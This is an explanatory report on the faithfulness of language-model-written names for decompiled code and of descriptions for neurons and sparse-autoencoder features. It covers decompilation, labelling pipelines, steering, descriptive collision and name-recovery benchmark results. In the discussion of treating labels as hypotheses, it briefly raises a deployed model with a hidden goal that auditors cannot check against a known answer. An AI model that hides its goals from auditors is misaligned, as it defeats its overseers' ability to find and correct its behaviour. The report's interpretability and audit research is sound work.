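# Model-written names and descriptions for decompiled code, neurons and sparse-autoencoder features: how faithful they are and how far people overtrust them

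## What is being labelled, and how models write the labels

Large language models now write names and short descriptions for things that people find hard to read. In software security, these are the variables and functions of programs whose source code is missing. In research on AI models, they are neurons and "features", small components of a neural network that respond to particular kinds of text. In this report, an artifact is a variable, function, neuron or feature, a label is its name or description, and the labelling model is the model that writes the label (often called the "explainer" in interpretability papers).

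An important difference between code and neural networks is that a programmer chose names for the program's variables, whereas nobody named the neurons. The program still behaves the same after its variable names are lost.

### What a compiler throws away

Programmers write source code in a language such as C, using names that remind them what each part is for. A compiler translates the source into machine code, the binary that a processor runs. *REFORGE* (Koller and Schmidt, 2026) describes compilation as a series of stages, each of which discards material that only human readers need. *DIRE* (Lacomis, Yin and colleagues, 2019) points out that the discarded material includes comments, variable names and any data types the programmer defined.

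Optimisation, which makes the program faster or smaller, does further damage. The compiler may copy a short function into the places that call it, merge identical pieces of code, or delete a function that nothing uses. Koller and Schmidt compiled 15 small test programs at four optimisation levels. They could evaluate 220 functions at the lowest level and 132 at the highest.

A compiler can save the names in a separate block of debugging data, usually in the DWARF format on Linux, which helps developers find bugs. Software vendors normally remove that block before they ship a program, leaving a stripped binary.

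An analyst reads one by running a decompiler such as Ghidra or Hex-Rays. The decompiler turns the bytes into assembly instructions, infers which memory locations behave like variables, what types they might have and where the loops and branches are, then prints C-like code. Part of this is guesswork. Lacomis and colleagues show a "for" loop and a "while" loop that compile to the same instructions, so the binary doesn't show which one the programmer wrote, and the decompiler picks whichever form is easier to read. It cannot guess names, so it prints placeholders such as VAR1 or param_1. A labelling model that reads this code is therefore working from an imperfect copy of the program. *FidelityGPT* (2025), a system for repairing decompiled code, also lists type errors, redundant variables and incorrect return behaviour among the faults in decompiler output.

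Here is an invented illustration of what a decompiler might print:

```
int FUN_00401a30(char *param_1, int param_2, char param_3)
{
  int local_c;
  int local_10;
  local_c = 0;
  for (local_10 = 0; local_10 < param_2; local_10 = local_10 + 1) {
    if (param_1[local_10] == param_3) {
      local_c = local_c + 1;
    }
  }
  return local_c;
}
```

And the same function after a model has renamed it:

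```
/* Counts how often a character occurs in a buffer. */
int count_char(char *buffer, int length, char target)
{
  int count;
  int i;
  count = 0;
  for (i = 0; i < length; i = i + 1) {
    if (buffer[i] == target) {
      count = count + 1;
    }
  }
  return count;
}
```

Both listings perform the same operations. The model has added six names and a comment, which are correct here. The original programmer may still have used a different name, perhaps `count_commas` if every caller passed a comma, but no one could tell that from the function's text alone.

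### How a model names code

Automatic naming is older than today's language models. DIRE, a 2019 system by Lacomis and colleagues, used a neural network designed only to name variables in decompiled code. Programmers tend to use the same names in similar code, so a network trained on enough C can guess what a loop counter or a destination buffer was probably called. DIRE worked as a decompiler plug-in that put a placeholder at each variable and passed the function's text and syntax tree to the network. The network returned a name for every placeholder, and the plug-in could then write these names into the listing.

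General-purpose language models now do the same work when prompted with a function's text, often with some context, and return names or comments. Koller and Schmidt gave seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, a function's decompiled text, its call relationships, a summary of its control flow and information about its local variables. They asked each model for three ranked candidate names. *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering*, a survey of 48 papers by Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026), also describes models that summarise functions in prose and annotate their logic.

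A function's new name then appears wherever other code calls it. An analyst reading one of those callers sees `count_char(...)` and may never open the function's body. A model that names the caller next can also use the earlier name as evidence.

To test whether a recovered name matches the lost one, researchers need programs whose original names they know. Lacomis and colleagues compiled open-source C projects from GitHub with debugging data and decompiled them with the original names in place. They then stripped the same binaries and decompiled them again. The two outputs do not correspond exactly, so they matched variables by the set of instruction addresses that access each one. The programmer's name for each matched variable is the reference name. This method only works for software that somebody can rebuild from source, so an analyst with an unknown piece of malware has no reference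 name, only the program's behaviour.

### Neurons, activations and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, which each layer updates in turn. A neuron is a single unit inside a layer. Its activation is the number it outputs for a given token, and researchers say the neuron "fires" when that number is high.

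In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write a description of every neuron in GPT-2, an older and much smaller model. OpenAI released all 307,200 descriptions. Many neurons were hard to describe briefly because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition: a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction that spans many neurons, and the directions overlap.

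A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to pull these directions apart. It takes an internal vector $x$ from the language model and computes a much longer list of activations,

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}),$$

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. From that list it rebuilds the original vector as $\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}$. Training rewards the SAE for making $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ and penalises it for using many non-zero entries, so it learns to explain each vector with a few active components out of a large stock. Each entry of $f$ is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of $W_{dec}$ is that feature's direction inside the language model.

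Some features are easy to recognise. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reports one in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that fires on references to the Golden Gate Bridge, including pictures of it. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how a feature for mathematics would fire on "integral" and "algebra", and one for typing errors would fire on "freind" and "recieve".

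SAEs often have too many features for people to label by hand. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 on average were active on any one token. Kim and colleagues give a typical range of 16,384 to 262,144 features per SAE, and a model can have one SAE for each layer. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers every layer of seven Qwen models, including the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, which has 64 layers with roughly 80,000 features each, or about five million in total. Spending one minute on each feature in the 34-million-feature SAE would take one person around 280 years of full-time work. According to Kim and colleagues, studies that inspect features by hand usually look at about a hundred.

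### How a model describes a feature

The standard method starts by running the language model over a large body of text and recording where each feature fires. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, used 10 million tokens of web text. For each feature, they picked 40 excerpts of 32 tokens in which it was active, marked where it fired and how strongly, and asked Llama 3.1 70B to describe the pattern. They estimated the cost at $200 per million features.

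EleutherAI, the research group behind that pipeline, published an earlier version in July 2024 with an example of what the labelling model sees. The excerpts contain the phrases "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", each between double angle brackets. A sensible label might be "idiomatic expressions". EleutherAI also tried additions such as step-by-step reasoning and extra statistics, but these did not improve the labels much, and the model tended to focus on irrelevant details and write vague labels.

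The choice of excerpts strongly affects the label. Labels written only from the top-activating examples, on which the feature fires most strongly, tend to be concise and to fit those examples, as Paulo and colleagues report, but they miss much of what the feature does at lower activation levels. Sampling evenly across all levels risks a label too broad to describe much. Recent methods mix the two. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses up to ten top-activating examples and five more from each quarter of the activation range. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the labelling model also sees documents on which the feature does not activate, and must answer in at most 20 words.

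The 	choice of corpus also limits the labels. In one SAE with 131,000 features per layer, Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features never fired in their 10 million tokens. With text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired. The choice of text can therefore make a feature look dead, or leave it with a label based on a few odd excerpts. Excerpts of 32 tokens are also too short to show a pattern that spans a page.

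### Labels from the output, and from the vector itself

Excerpts show when a feature fires but not what effect it has. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might be preparing the model to capitalise the next word or counting sentences, and "fires on full stops" would be a true description either way.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, write labels from a feature's effect on the model's output instead. One of their methods, VocabProj, multiplies the feature's direction by the matrix that the model uses to score possible next tokens. This gives a list of tokens the feature should promote or suppress, and the labelling model describes the list. The other method, TokenChange, takes more compute. It forces the feature's activation to a high value while the model processes random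 prompts, and records which token scores change most. Forcing an activation up or down like this is called steering.

One of their features fires mainly on text about business and finance, but it promotes the idea of war in the output. Neither fact is much use alone, but together they suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Other features make sense only when you look at their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues call features "output features" when that effect is easy to put into words. EleutherAI describes one that fires on assorted function words and punctuation, with no visible pattern, but promotes "her", "she" and "herself".

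Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, has added some of this evidence to its labelling method. The new method, described in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025), gives the labelling model the tokens that a feature promotes and the tokens that come right after its strongest firing. One feature's label changed from "citation numbers" under an older prompt to "say 8" with the new evidence, because the next token was always an 8.

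A newer approach asks a model to describe a feature from its vector alone, without excerpts. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) add the vector to the labelling model's internal state partway through a fixed prompt, and the model writes a description. They train the model on thousands of existing Neuronpedia labels, which were themselves written from top-activating examples. They filter out the weaker labels but say the rest are not established ground truth, so the model may well learn some of the labels' mistakes.

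Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model as a pair, without using existing labels. A verbaliser turns an internal vector into text, and a reconstructor tries to recover the vector from the text alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction but does not require the text to be true, and the verbaliser's text is sometimes false about what the model has just read. The verbaliser was built for whole activation vectors, each a blend of many features. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, tried it on single SAE features and got passable labels for some. They call the experiment "super unscientific" and do not know why it works.

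### Who reads the labels

Labels for code are meant for reverse engineers, who work out what a program does without its source code. Malware analysts read decompiled code to learn what an attacker's program will do, vulnerability researchers read it to find flaws, and maintainers read it to patch old programs. Lacomis and colleagues describe a malware case in which responders studied the code of a botnet that had infected 180,000 machines, predicted which internet domains it would contact next, and redirected it to their own servers.

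Descriptions of features have a smaller audience, mostly interpretability researchers. Neuronpedia lets them search more than 50 million features and other vectors by the text of their labels, so whether anyone finds a feature can depend on its label. Lin says labels save time because a reader can grasp a feature without going through its excerpts. Some of these readers are auditors, who look for dangerous or deceptive behaviour in a model before its release. Kim and colleagues built their inspection tool for researchers who check features ahead of such audits, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their verbaliser in Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

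The evidence behind a label, and the means of checking it, depend on the artifact:

| Artifact | What the labelling model sees | What could count as ground truth |
|---|---|---|
| Variable in decompiled code | The function around it, with placeholder names and sometimes wrong types | The reference name, if a build with debugging data exists; how the code uses the variable |
| Decompiled function | Its C-like text, often with its callers and callees | The reference name, if one exists; the function's exact behaviour |
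| Neuron | Text excerpts with the neuron's activations | No original name; measured activations and effects on the output |
| SAE feature | Marked excerpts, the tokens it promotes, or its vector alone | No original name; measured activations and the results of steering |

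## What it takes for a label to be faithful

A label is faithful if it correctly describes what the artifact does. Similarly, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) calls an explanation of a neural network faithful if the role it assigns to an internal state is the role that state plays in producing the output. But labels can make different kinds of claim, since a neuron's label may describe its inputs, as in "fires on full stops", or its effects, as in "capitalises the next word".

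When people call a label good, they may mean any of four things:

| What "good" can mean | For code | For a neuron or feature |
|---|---|---|
| Reference match | The programmer used this name | Does not apply, since nobody named it |
| Descriptive accuracy | The variable holds this, or the function computes this | It fires on this kind of text and stays silent on the rest |
| Causal accuracy | Running the code has this effect on the rest of the program | Changing its activation changes the output in this way |
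| Distinctness | The name fits this function and not its neighbours | The description fits this feature and not its neighbours |

Readability and plausibility are separate from all four. A label is readable if people understand it quickly, and plausible if it seems likely to them given what they have seen so far. A false label can easily be both. Kim and colleagues show two SAE features that fire on tokens beginning with "sta". Suppose one of them skipped "state" and the other fired only on "state". The natural label for the first feature, "words beginning with sta", would be slightly wrong, but the accurate label, "words beginning with sta, except state", would look like a mistake.

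Text can also be fluent because of a training choice unrelated to accuracy. Anthropic's verbaliser produces fluent English because the researchers first trained it on summaries by Claude, then penalised it for drifting from that style. As Šekrst and Geld point out, reconstructing a vector does not by itself require readable text.

### A name that differs from the programmer's

Suppose the programmer of `count_char` had called its second parameter `size`, and the model named it `length`. An exact comparison with the original name would count this as an error. But the function uses the number only to decide when to stop looping, and a `char` in C takes up one byte, so the number of characters equals the number of bytes and `length` wouldn't mislead a reader.

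A variable's name is faithful if it matches how the code uses the variable, even if the programmer chose a different name. For an array of ten four-byte integers, programmers often use "length" for the number of elements, which is 10, and "size" for the number of bytes, which is 40. If the code passes a variable to `memcpy` as the number of bytes to copy, an analyst who sees it named `length` and takes it to mean 10 elements could miss a copy that runs past the end of its destination. If the variable instead limits a loop over the elements, `length` is a better name, even if the programmer called it `size`.

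Reference names can be poor. Programmers use names like `tmp` and `n`, and they sometimes change what a variable holds without renaming it. A model that recovers an outdated name scores as a match but misleads the analyst. The programmer also knew things that the code does not show, such as that a function was meant only to count commas, so a mismatch may mean that the model described the operation correctly but missed its purpose. A match is therefore decent evidence of faithfulness where the original names were good, but a label can be faithful without matching.

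### A true label that is too broad

The label "words" fits every excerpt on which a text feature fires, but it is useless because readers also expect a label to show when the feature doesn't fire. Paulo and colleagues say a good label should work as a classifier that separates texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. A typical feature fires in less than 0.01% of contexts, so a label that fits 1% of all text would cover at least a hundred times as much text as the feature responds to, even if it fit every text that activates the feature.

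Some broad labels are easy to catch. When Meng and colleagues filter labels for training, they tell the judging model to score a vague umbrella label 2 and a collection of unrelated items 1, and to be wary of words like "things" and "terms". Function names can also be too broad, as with `process_data`, which is true of almost any function.

Other labels are too broad in ways their wording doesn't show. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) points out that a label about content implies that the feature responds to that content however it is written. A feature labelled "weather forecasts" should then fire on forecasts in Russian and forecasts in unusual wording. If the feature fires only on English forecasts, the label is too broad, although it fits every excerpt in an English corpus.

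Sometimes no short label fits a feature. The LessWrong post *how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature* compares two labels for a feature in Gemma 3 27B. One is about instructional text on Redbubble, a print-on-demand website, and the other is about e-commerce listings and selling guides in general. The three excerpts that activate the feature most strongly mention Redbubble. The fourth looks like the FAQ of a shop that sells honey, which only the broader label covers. Neither label fits the seventh, a note about a software bug fix, or the eighth, which is about Veerappan, an Indian bandit. The problem may be the feature rather than the label. Kim and colleagues put features that fire on a mixture of unrelated text in a separate category, because rewriting the label would not help.

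### A label that fits the inputs and misses the effect

A function called `check_password` might compare a password correctly and also send a copy of it to a stranger's server. The name accurately describes what the function returns but omits the side effect, which a malware analyst most needs to know about. An analyst can find both the return value and the side effect by reading the function's body and whatever it calls. A feature's cause and effect are in different places, because what makes it fire depends on the layers before it and what it does depends on the layers after it.

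Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured how often features both activate on certain tokens and make the model more likely to produce them. They sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models and listed the 20 tokens that each feature's direction most promotes. A feature's input score is the share of its top-activating tokens that appear on its list. Its output score is based on how much amplifying the feature raises the model's probability of producing a listed token. Few features scored high on both. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, those in the last third tended to show the opposite pattern, and those in between scored low on both.

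Two of their examples show the difference. A feature in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but amplifying it does not make the model write "primary". At high strength the model repeats "school school school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. A feature in layer 22 promotes "hair", and amplifying it moderately produces a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair is a mess. Its input score is zero because the tokens it fires on are not the ones it promotes. Those tokens may still follow a pattern, so a label written from its excerpts could describe them accurately and never mention hair.

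Paulo and colleagues describe a similar feature in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation. It fires where such a word is likely to come next, and those places have little else in common. The labelling model can describe the feature's effect just by identifying which words appear, but it would have to work out roughly what Gemma had computed up to that point to describe the inputs properly.

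The two sides often agree. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 100 SAE features and compared labels based on their excerpts with labels based on the tokens they promote, using only labels that had passed tests on both inputs and outputs. In 41% of cases the labels were similar. In 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, as with the "trade war" feature, and in another 23% the output-based label was a more general version of the other. The remaining 13% had no clear relation. Researchers now often grade the two kinds of accuracy separately. *SAEExplainer* (2026), for example, gives each label an input score and an output score.

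A causal label also needs to specify how strongly the feature is steered. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in a small Qwen model whose top excerpts suggest the label "AI self-disclaimer", meaning statements like "as an AI, I don't have feelings". Without steering, the model wrote such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Strong amplification of the feature reduced the rate to zero, and at a medium setting the model sometimes answered in the voice of a contemplative philosopher. Only a minority of those philosophical samples were fully coherent, so part of the effect may be damage to the model. The researchers found a cleaner case in Gemma, where suppressing a disclaimer feature led the model to speak as "we".

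### From when a feature fires to what the model uses it for

People often see that a label predicts a feature's activations and conclude that they know what the model uses the feature for. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. On the texts tested, the label predicts when the feature fires.
2. It would also do so on other texts, so the feature tracks the property that the label names.
3. What a feature tracks determines what happens to the output when the feature changes.
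4. The model relies on that effect when it runs normally.

A researcher can check the first premise by measurement. The second is an ordinary generalisation. It can fail, as with a feature that only responds to English, but testing on more varied text will usually expose the failure. The third premise is false in general.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove this for any evidence that comes only from watching a model process ordinary prompts. Let $H$ be the model's internal activations on a prompt, $F(H)$ its score for some answer, and $\Delta(H)$ the change that a researcher makes to the activations. To a first approximation, the average effect of the change is

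$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right],$$

which depends on how steeply the output rises or falls in the direction of the edit.

The proof builds a second model that looks the same from the outside. Ordinary prompts move the activations in some directions and leave others unexplored. Take an unexplored direction $\zeta$, at right angles to all the observed movement, and define

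$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^\top (x - x_1),$$

where $x_1$ is one of the observed activations. The added term is zero for every activation that the prompts produce, so the two models give identical answers and any statistic about them comes out the same. But an edit that pushes partly along $\zeta$ has a different effect in the second model. If $\bar{u}$ is the average edit, the effect differs by $\bar{u}^\top \zeta$, and since $\zeta$ can have any length and either sign, the same observations are compatible with any effect at all. Guo and colleagues apply the argument to statistics that rank features. It should also cover a label that a model writes from excerpts alone, because the excerpts are the same kind of evidence.

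The proof matters most when there are few prompts. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, each group contained at most eleven, and nearly all of the typical edit pointed in directions that the prompts did not cover. A large corpus would cover many more, so the practical results matter as much as the theorem. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, the researchers switched off single features and checked whether the answer became more or less likely. Predictions based on the gradient $\nabla F$ were right in 91–97% of the cases where something changed, compared with 17–35% for predictions based on how activations and outputs vary together. Some of the second method's errors may come from features that never fire on the last token, for which it predicts no change.

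They also give an example from Gemma 2 9B, which they picked after seeing the results. The model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Switching off the feature ranked first for this task barely changed that probability. Switching off the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the activations much less.

Researchers can still measure the effect, because they have the whole model and can compute the gradient or steer the feature and observe what changes. That replaces the third premise with a measurement, but still leaves the fourth. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), uses a toy example to show how a successful intervention can mislead. The toy model has three internal numbers and outputs the sum of the second and third. Input A produces (2,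 0, 1) and an output of 1. Input B produces (0, 0, 0) and an output of 0. The first number differs between the inputs, but no later step uses it. The second could affect the output, but is always zero in normal use.

A feature along the direction (1, 1, 0) distinguishes A from B because it responds to the first number. Copying the feature's value from A into B changes (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0), and the output rises to 1, the same as for A. The model normally gets its answer from the third number, which the edit didn't change, so this result can mislead a researcher into thinking the model uses the feature.

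The opposite mistake is also possible, because a model may have several ways to do the same job. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found three features in Qwen that they could suppress one at a time without harming unrelated tasks. When they suppressed all three together, some recipes and instructions for changing a tyre turned into sentences full of placeholders. Someone who had only tested the features separately might have concluded that the model didn't need them.

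Anthropic provides a better-supported case. Its researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and a feature for Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld treat this as the best available standard, but caution that the features came from a substitute network trained to imitate Claude. However, the researchers measured the effect in Claude itself, so if their account of the features had been badly wrong, their prediction would probably have failed.

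### When many features share one description

A label can be accurate about a feature and still fail to distinguish it from other features. Templeton and colleagues list the five features that fire most strongly on the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". One is for the bridge itself, and the others are for the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases that contain "Golden Gate", the word "bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and landmarks such as Machu Picchu. "Bridges" would be a fair short label for at least three of them.

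McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, argues that shared labels are built into the practice of labelling features with short phrases. An SAE may have far more features than there are short phrases anyone would naturally use, so many features must share a label, however accurate each label is. McCann calls this descriptive collision, and it is the reverse of the familiar problem that one neuron can have several meanings.

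The usual scores can't detect whether a label distinguishes a feature from similar ones, because they only test how well the label predicts that one feature's activations. Two features that fire on the same texts and have the same label must get the same score. Few pairs will match so exactly, but features with the same label probably fire on similar text. A high score for "plural nouns" therefore doesn't show that the label fits one feature better than another. McCann adds that a labelling model optimised to score well may learn to produce generic labels that are true of a whole group.

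To measure the problem, McCann reanalysed labels that human experts had written for an earlier study of how features interact. The data cover 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M. (McCann's counts for the two models, 470 and 277 with one duplicate, do not add up to 722.) The features have only 235 different labels, and 82.1% of them share a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" is used for 101 features across 18 layers.

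McCann also calculates how much a label narrows down which feature someone is talking about. If $N$ is the number of features and $n_a$ is the number that carry label $a$, a label provides on average

$$I = \log_2 N - \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

bits of information. Identifying one feature out of 722 takes about 9.5 bits, and the labels provide 6.65. The missing 2.85 bits mean that someone who has read the label is still choosing between about seven features.

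These figures probably overstate how common collision is in a whole SAE. The earlier study was about grammatical agreement, so its features were bound to include many for plural nouns and verbs. Some sharing of labels is also harmless, as McCann accepts, since a model may represent the same thing in several layers. Stating the layer would separate some of these features, but not the ten labelled "she", which are all in the same place in the network. The experts' labels were also very short, averaging three words, and their optional notes often contained the missing detail, such as that one "plural nouns" feature fires in algebra and another in several languages.

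McCann generated no new model-written labels but predicts that collision is at least as bad among them, because labelling models see less evidence than the experts did and write in a narrower style. This is plausible but untested. Counting identical labels might not reveal the problem, since a model can describe two features in different words with the same meaning. As a remedy, McCann proposes testing a label on texts where the feature fires and its closest neighbour doesn't, and the other way round.

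A text can also identify an artifact without describing it correctly. Šekrst and Geld imagine a verbaliser that describes a state as firing on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to rebuild the vector. If the second part said instead that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the reconstruction could be almost as good. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers deleted individual claims about the input from such texts. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction most, but deleting false claims on a related subject worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. False claims can evidently help to locate a vector if they are close enough to the truth.

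### Hypothesis or pointer

How much of this a label has to get right depends on what it is for. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 studies of SAEs, write that "a feature description is a hypothesis about its behavior". They therefore expect a label to be specific enough to be wrong, to make clear whether it concerns inputs or effects, and to be tested on cases that the labelling model did not see. They rate a label as weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples, and as moderately supported if it also correctly predicts where the feature fires and doesn't fire on new text. Strong support requires tests on near misses and counterexamples, and the label must also distinguish the feature from similar ones. A new label from the standard method has only weak support. Even a strongly supported label is only a well-tested description, and they ask for separate evidence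 before anyone claims that the model uses the feature in a certain way.

Some labels are hard to test. Šekrst and Geld agree that researchers should treat explanations as hypotheses and confirm them by other means, but point out that this works best for ordinary behaviour. If an explanation suggests that a model has a hidden goal, researchers can check it in a test model where they planted the goal themselves, but in a model that people actually use, they have no known answer to compare it with.

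Other researchers treat labels as pointers that help people find evidence but need not fully summarize it. Templeton and colleagues found interesting features mainly by running a prompt and inspecting the ones that fired most strongly. They say labels made this much easier by giving each feature a kind of "variable name". *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a paper about how AI agents use tools, calls its labels "brief interpretability anchors" and warns that they are not definitive names for parts of the model.

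*how a failed experiment broke and fixed my view on feature* reaches a similar view, that labels should suit the task at hand. Its author tried three labelling methods on 40 features, and all the labels scored close to chance. The author came to this view after noticing that Anthropic's attribution graphs, which trace how features influence one another on a single prompt, use labels with no scores. A sceptic could object that this changes the standard after the labels failed to meet it. But the test was poor, as the author admits, because all three methods worked from a feature's five strongest excerpts and the labels then had to predict the next ten, and weaker excerpts often look quite different.

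A label used as a pointer can be incomplete or share its wording with other labels, because a feature's index number or a function's address already identifies it. But the label still has to lead people to the right place. Someone who searches Neuronpedia for "war" will not find the feature that promotes war-related output if its label mentions only business and finance. A vague label would have done less harm if it had prompted them to look at the feature. Treating labels as pointers also works only if people look at the feature or function itself. An analyst who reads a function's name in a caller, without opening the function, is relying on the name as a claim about what the function does.

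Labels are easier to check in code, where the function's body contains the complete computation. A feature's label usually comes with a page of excerpts, often the same strongly activating ones the model used to write the label, so someone who checks the label against that page will tend to find that it fits.

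## How often names for decompiled variables and functions are wrong

Researchers usually judge a model's names by comparing them with the programmers' original names. Recent models rarely reproduce a function's original name, and the names they give often share no words with it. A different name can be just as accurate, so these mismatches do not show that most of the models' names are wrong. Very few studies have tried to count the wrong names.

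### Seven general-purpose models on function names

Koller and Schmidt scored 4,837 names that their seven models gave to functions in the 15 test programs. Their main measure, token F1, splits each name into words and checks how many the two names share. If $P$ is the share of the model's words that appear in the reference name, and $R$ is the share of the reference name's words that the model found, then

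$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The reference name for one function was `mat_multiply`. The answer `matrix_multiply` would score 0.5, because each name has two words and they share one. A model's actual answer, "matrix multiplication", means the same thing but scored zero because it shares no word with the reference.

The models' average token F1 ranged from about 0.18 to 0.29. The median was zero because, for more than half of the functions, the model's top choice shared no word with the name the programmer chose. Between 1.9% and 7.1% of the names matched exactly, ignoring capitals and underscores.

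To see how many of the zeros were like "matrix multiplication", Koller and Schmidt compared the names again with a language model that measures similarity of meaning. Only 5% of randomly paired names scored above 0.65, but 19.3% of the zero-scoring answers did. After subtracting the 5% expected by chance, they conclude that about one in seven of the zeros was a reasonable name, or about 8% of all the answers. They present this 8% as a bound on how much token F1 misses, but it is an estimate, because the similarity measure rates a true pair of names above a mismatched pair only 78% of the time. Still, the other zero-scoring answers were on average hardly closer to their references than random names were (0.54 against 0.53), so there are probably not many more near-synonyms among them.

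A model's name for a function or variable can differ completely from the reference name and still describe the code correctly, and the code often gives few clues to the name the programmer chose. Excluding Ghidra's placeholders, Koller and Schmidt found that the typical stripped function contained only two meaningful words from names. Mostly the same functions were hard for all seven models, which suggests that missing information limits them more than differences in ability do.

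For 13.6–26.7% of functions, one of a model's three suggestions was closer to the reference than its top choice. But an analyst would have trouble picking it out, because the models' stated confidence always followed their own ranking, and choosing the suggestion that best matched the words in the function made the results slightly worse.

Koller and Schmidt warn against applying these scores to other software, because they wrote the test programs themselves and used one compiler and one decompiler. The newest models they tested also date from late 2025.

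People would do badly on exact matching too. *How Developers Choose Names* (2021) asked developers to name things in described programming scenarios and estimated how often two of them would choose the same name. If a share $p_i$ of developers choose name $i$, that probability is $\sum_i p_i^2$. For example, if half choose `count`, 30% choose `total` and 20% choose `n`, it is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 38%. The median in the study was 6.9%. Two later studies got similar results, with 4.9% in *Using Non-Verbal Expressions as a Tool in Naming Research* (2021) and 6.0% in *Reproducing, Extending, and Analyzing Naming Experiments* (2024). The comparison with models is loose, because these developers worked from descriptions and not from decompiled code, but names can clearly be good even when only a few percent match exactly.

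### Results across processors and compiler settings

*REBENCH* (Won, Ma and Jin, 2026) reports a larger test that covers variables and types as well as functions. Won and colleagues took seven open models, released between 2023 and 2025 with 13 to 15 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one on functions from the same collection as the test set. They then tested the models on 40,000 other decompiled functions, 2,500 for each combination of four processor families and four optimisation levels. They scored names with an F1 measure that accepts synonyms and common abbreviations, but required types to match exactly.

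The table shows the best score among the seven models. A range means the score varied with the optimisation level.

| Processor | Function names | Variable names, no optimisation | Variable names, with optimisation | Types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x86 (32-bit) | 0.37–0.38 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| x64 | 0.15–0.16 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.03–0.04 |
| ARM | 0.11–0.13 | 0.24 | 0.13–0.14 | 0.04–0.05 |
| MIPS | 0.06–0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05–0.08 | 0.02–0.06 |

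Optimisation made variable names much less accurate on x64 and ARM, where the compiler's rearrangements remove clues about what each variable is for. It had little effect on function names. Koller and Schmidt also found little effect on function names when they compared the same functions at the lowest and highest optimisation levels. The average change in token F1 ranged from -0.006 to +0.033, depending on the model.

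These scores are low partly because the models didn't always propose a name. When asked for ten names, they often left some out. Some models wrote so much reasoning that they ran out of space before answering, and others returned one of Ghidra's own placeholders. Missing names and placeholders lower the score but don't mislead anyone.

The scores also depend heavily on the tools and the test data. Won and colleagues tested the models on 500 functions from the firmware of small devices, using two decompilers. The five better models scored 0.16–0.20 on variable names with Ghidra, whose output had been used for fine-tuning, but 0.01–0.03 with IDA Pro. Scores for the same system can also differ between studies. AsmDepictor, an older system for naming functions, scored 0.715 in its developers' evaluation and 0.05 in a test by the developers of a rival system.

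### Why earlier systems scored much higher

DIRE, the 2019 system by Lacomis and colleagues, recovered 74.3% of variable names exactly, but most of those matches were in functions that also appeared in its training data. Variable names are often short and conventional, like `len`, which makes them easier to match than function names.

Lacomis and colleagues kept each binary in either the training data or the test data, but many programs include the same libraries, so identical functions still ended up in both. DIRE recovered 85.5% of the names in functions that also appeared in the training data and 35.3% in the rest. Its overall rate of 74.3% implies that about 78% of the tested variables came from functions it had trained on. Pal, Bajaj and colleagues (2024), in *Len or index or count, anything but v1*, later reported a 79.9% overlap between DIRE's training and test functions.

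Lacomis and colleagues defend the overlap as realistic, since the programs analysts study also contain well-known libraries. Pal and colleagues point out that analysts don't need a model for library functions, because existing tools can recognise them by their signatures. The 35.3% figure is therefore a better guide to how well DIRE would do on the new parts of an unfamiliar program.

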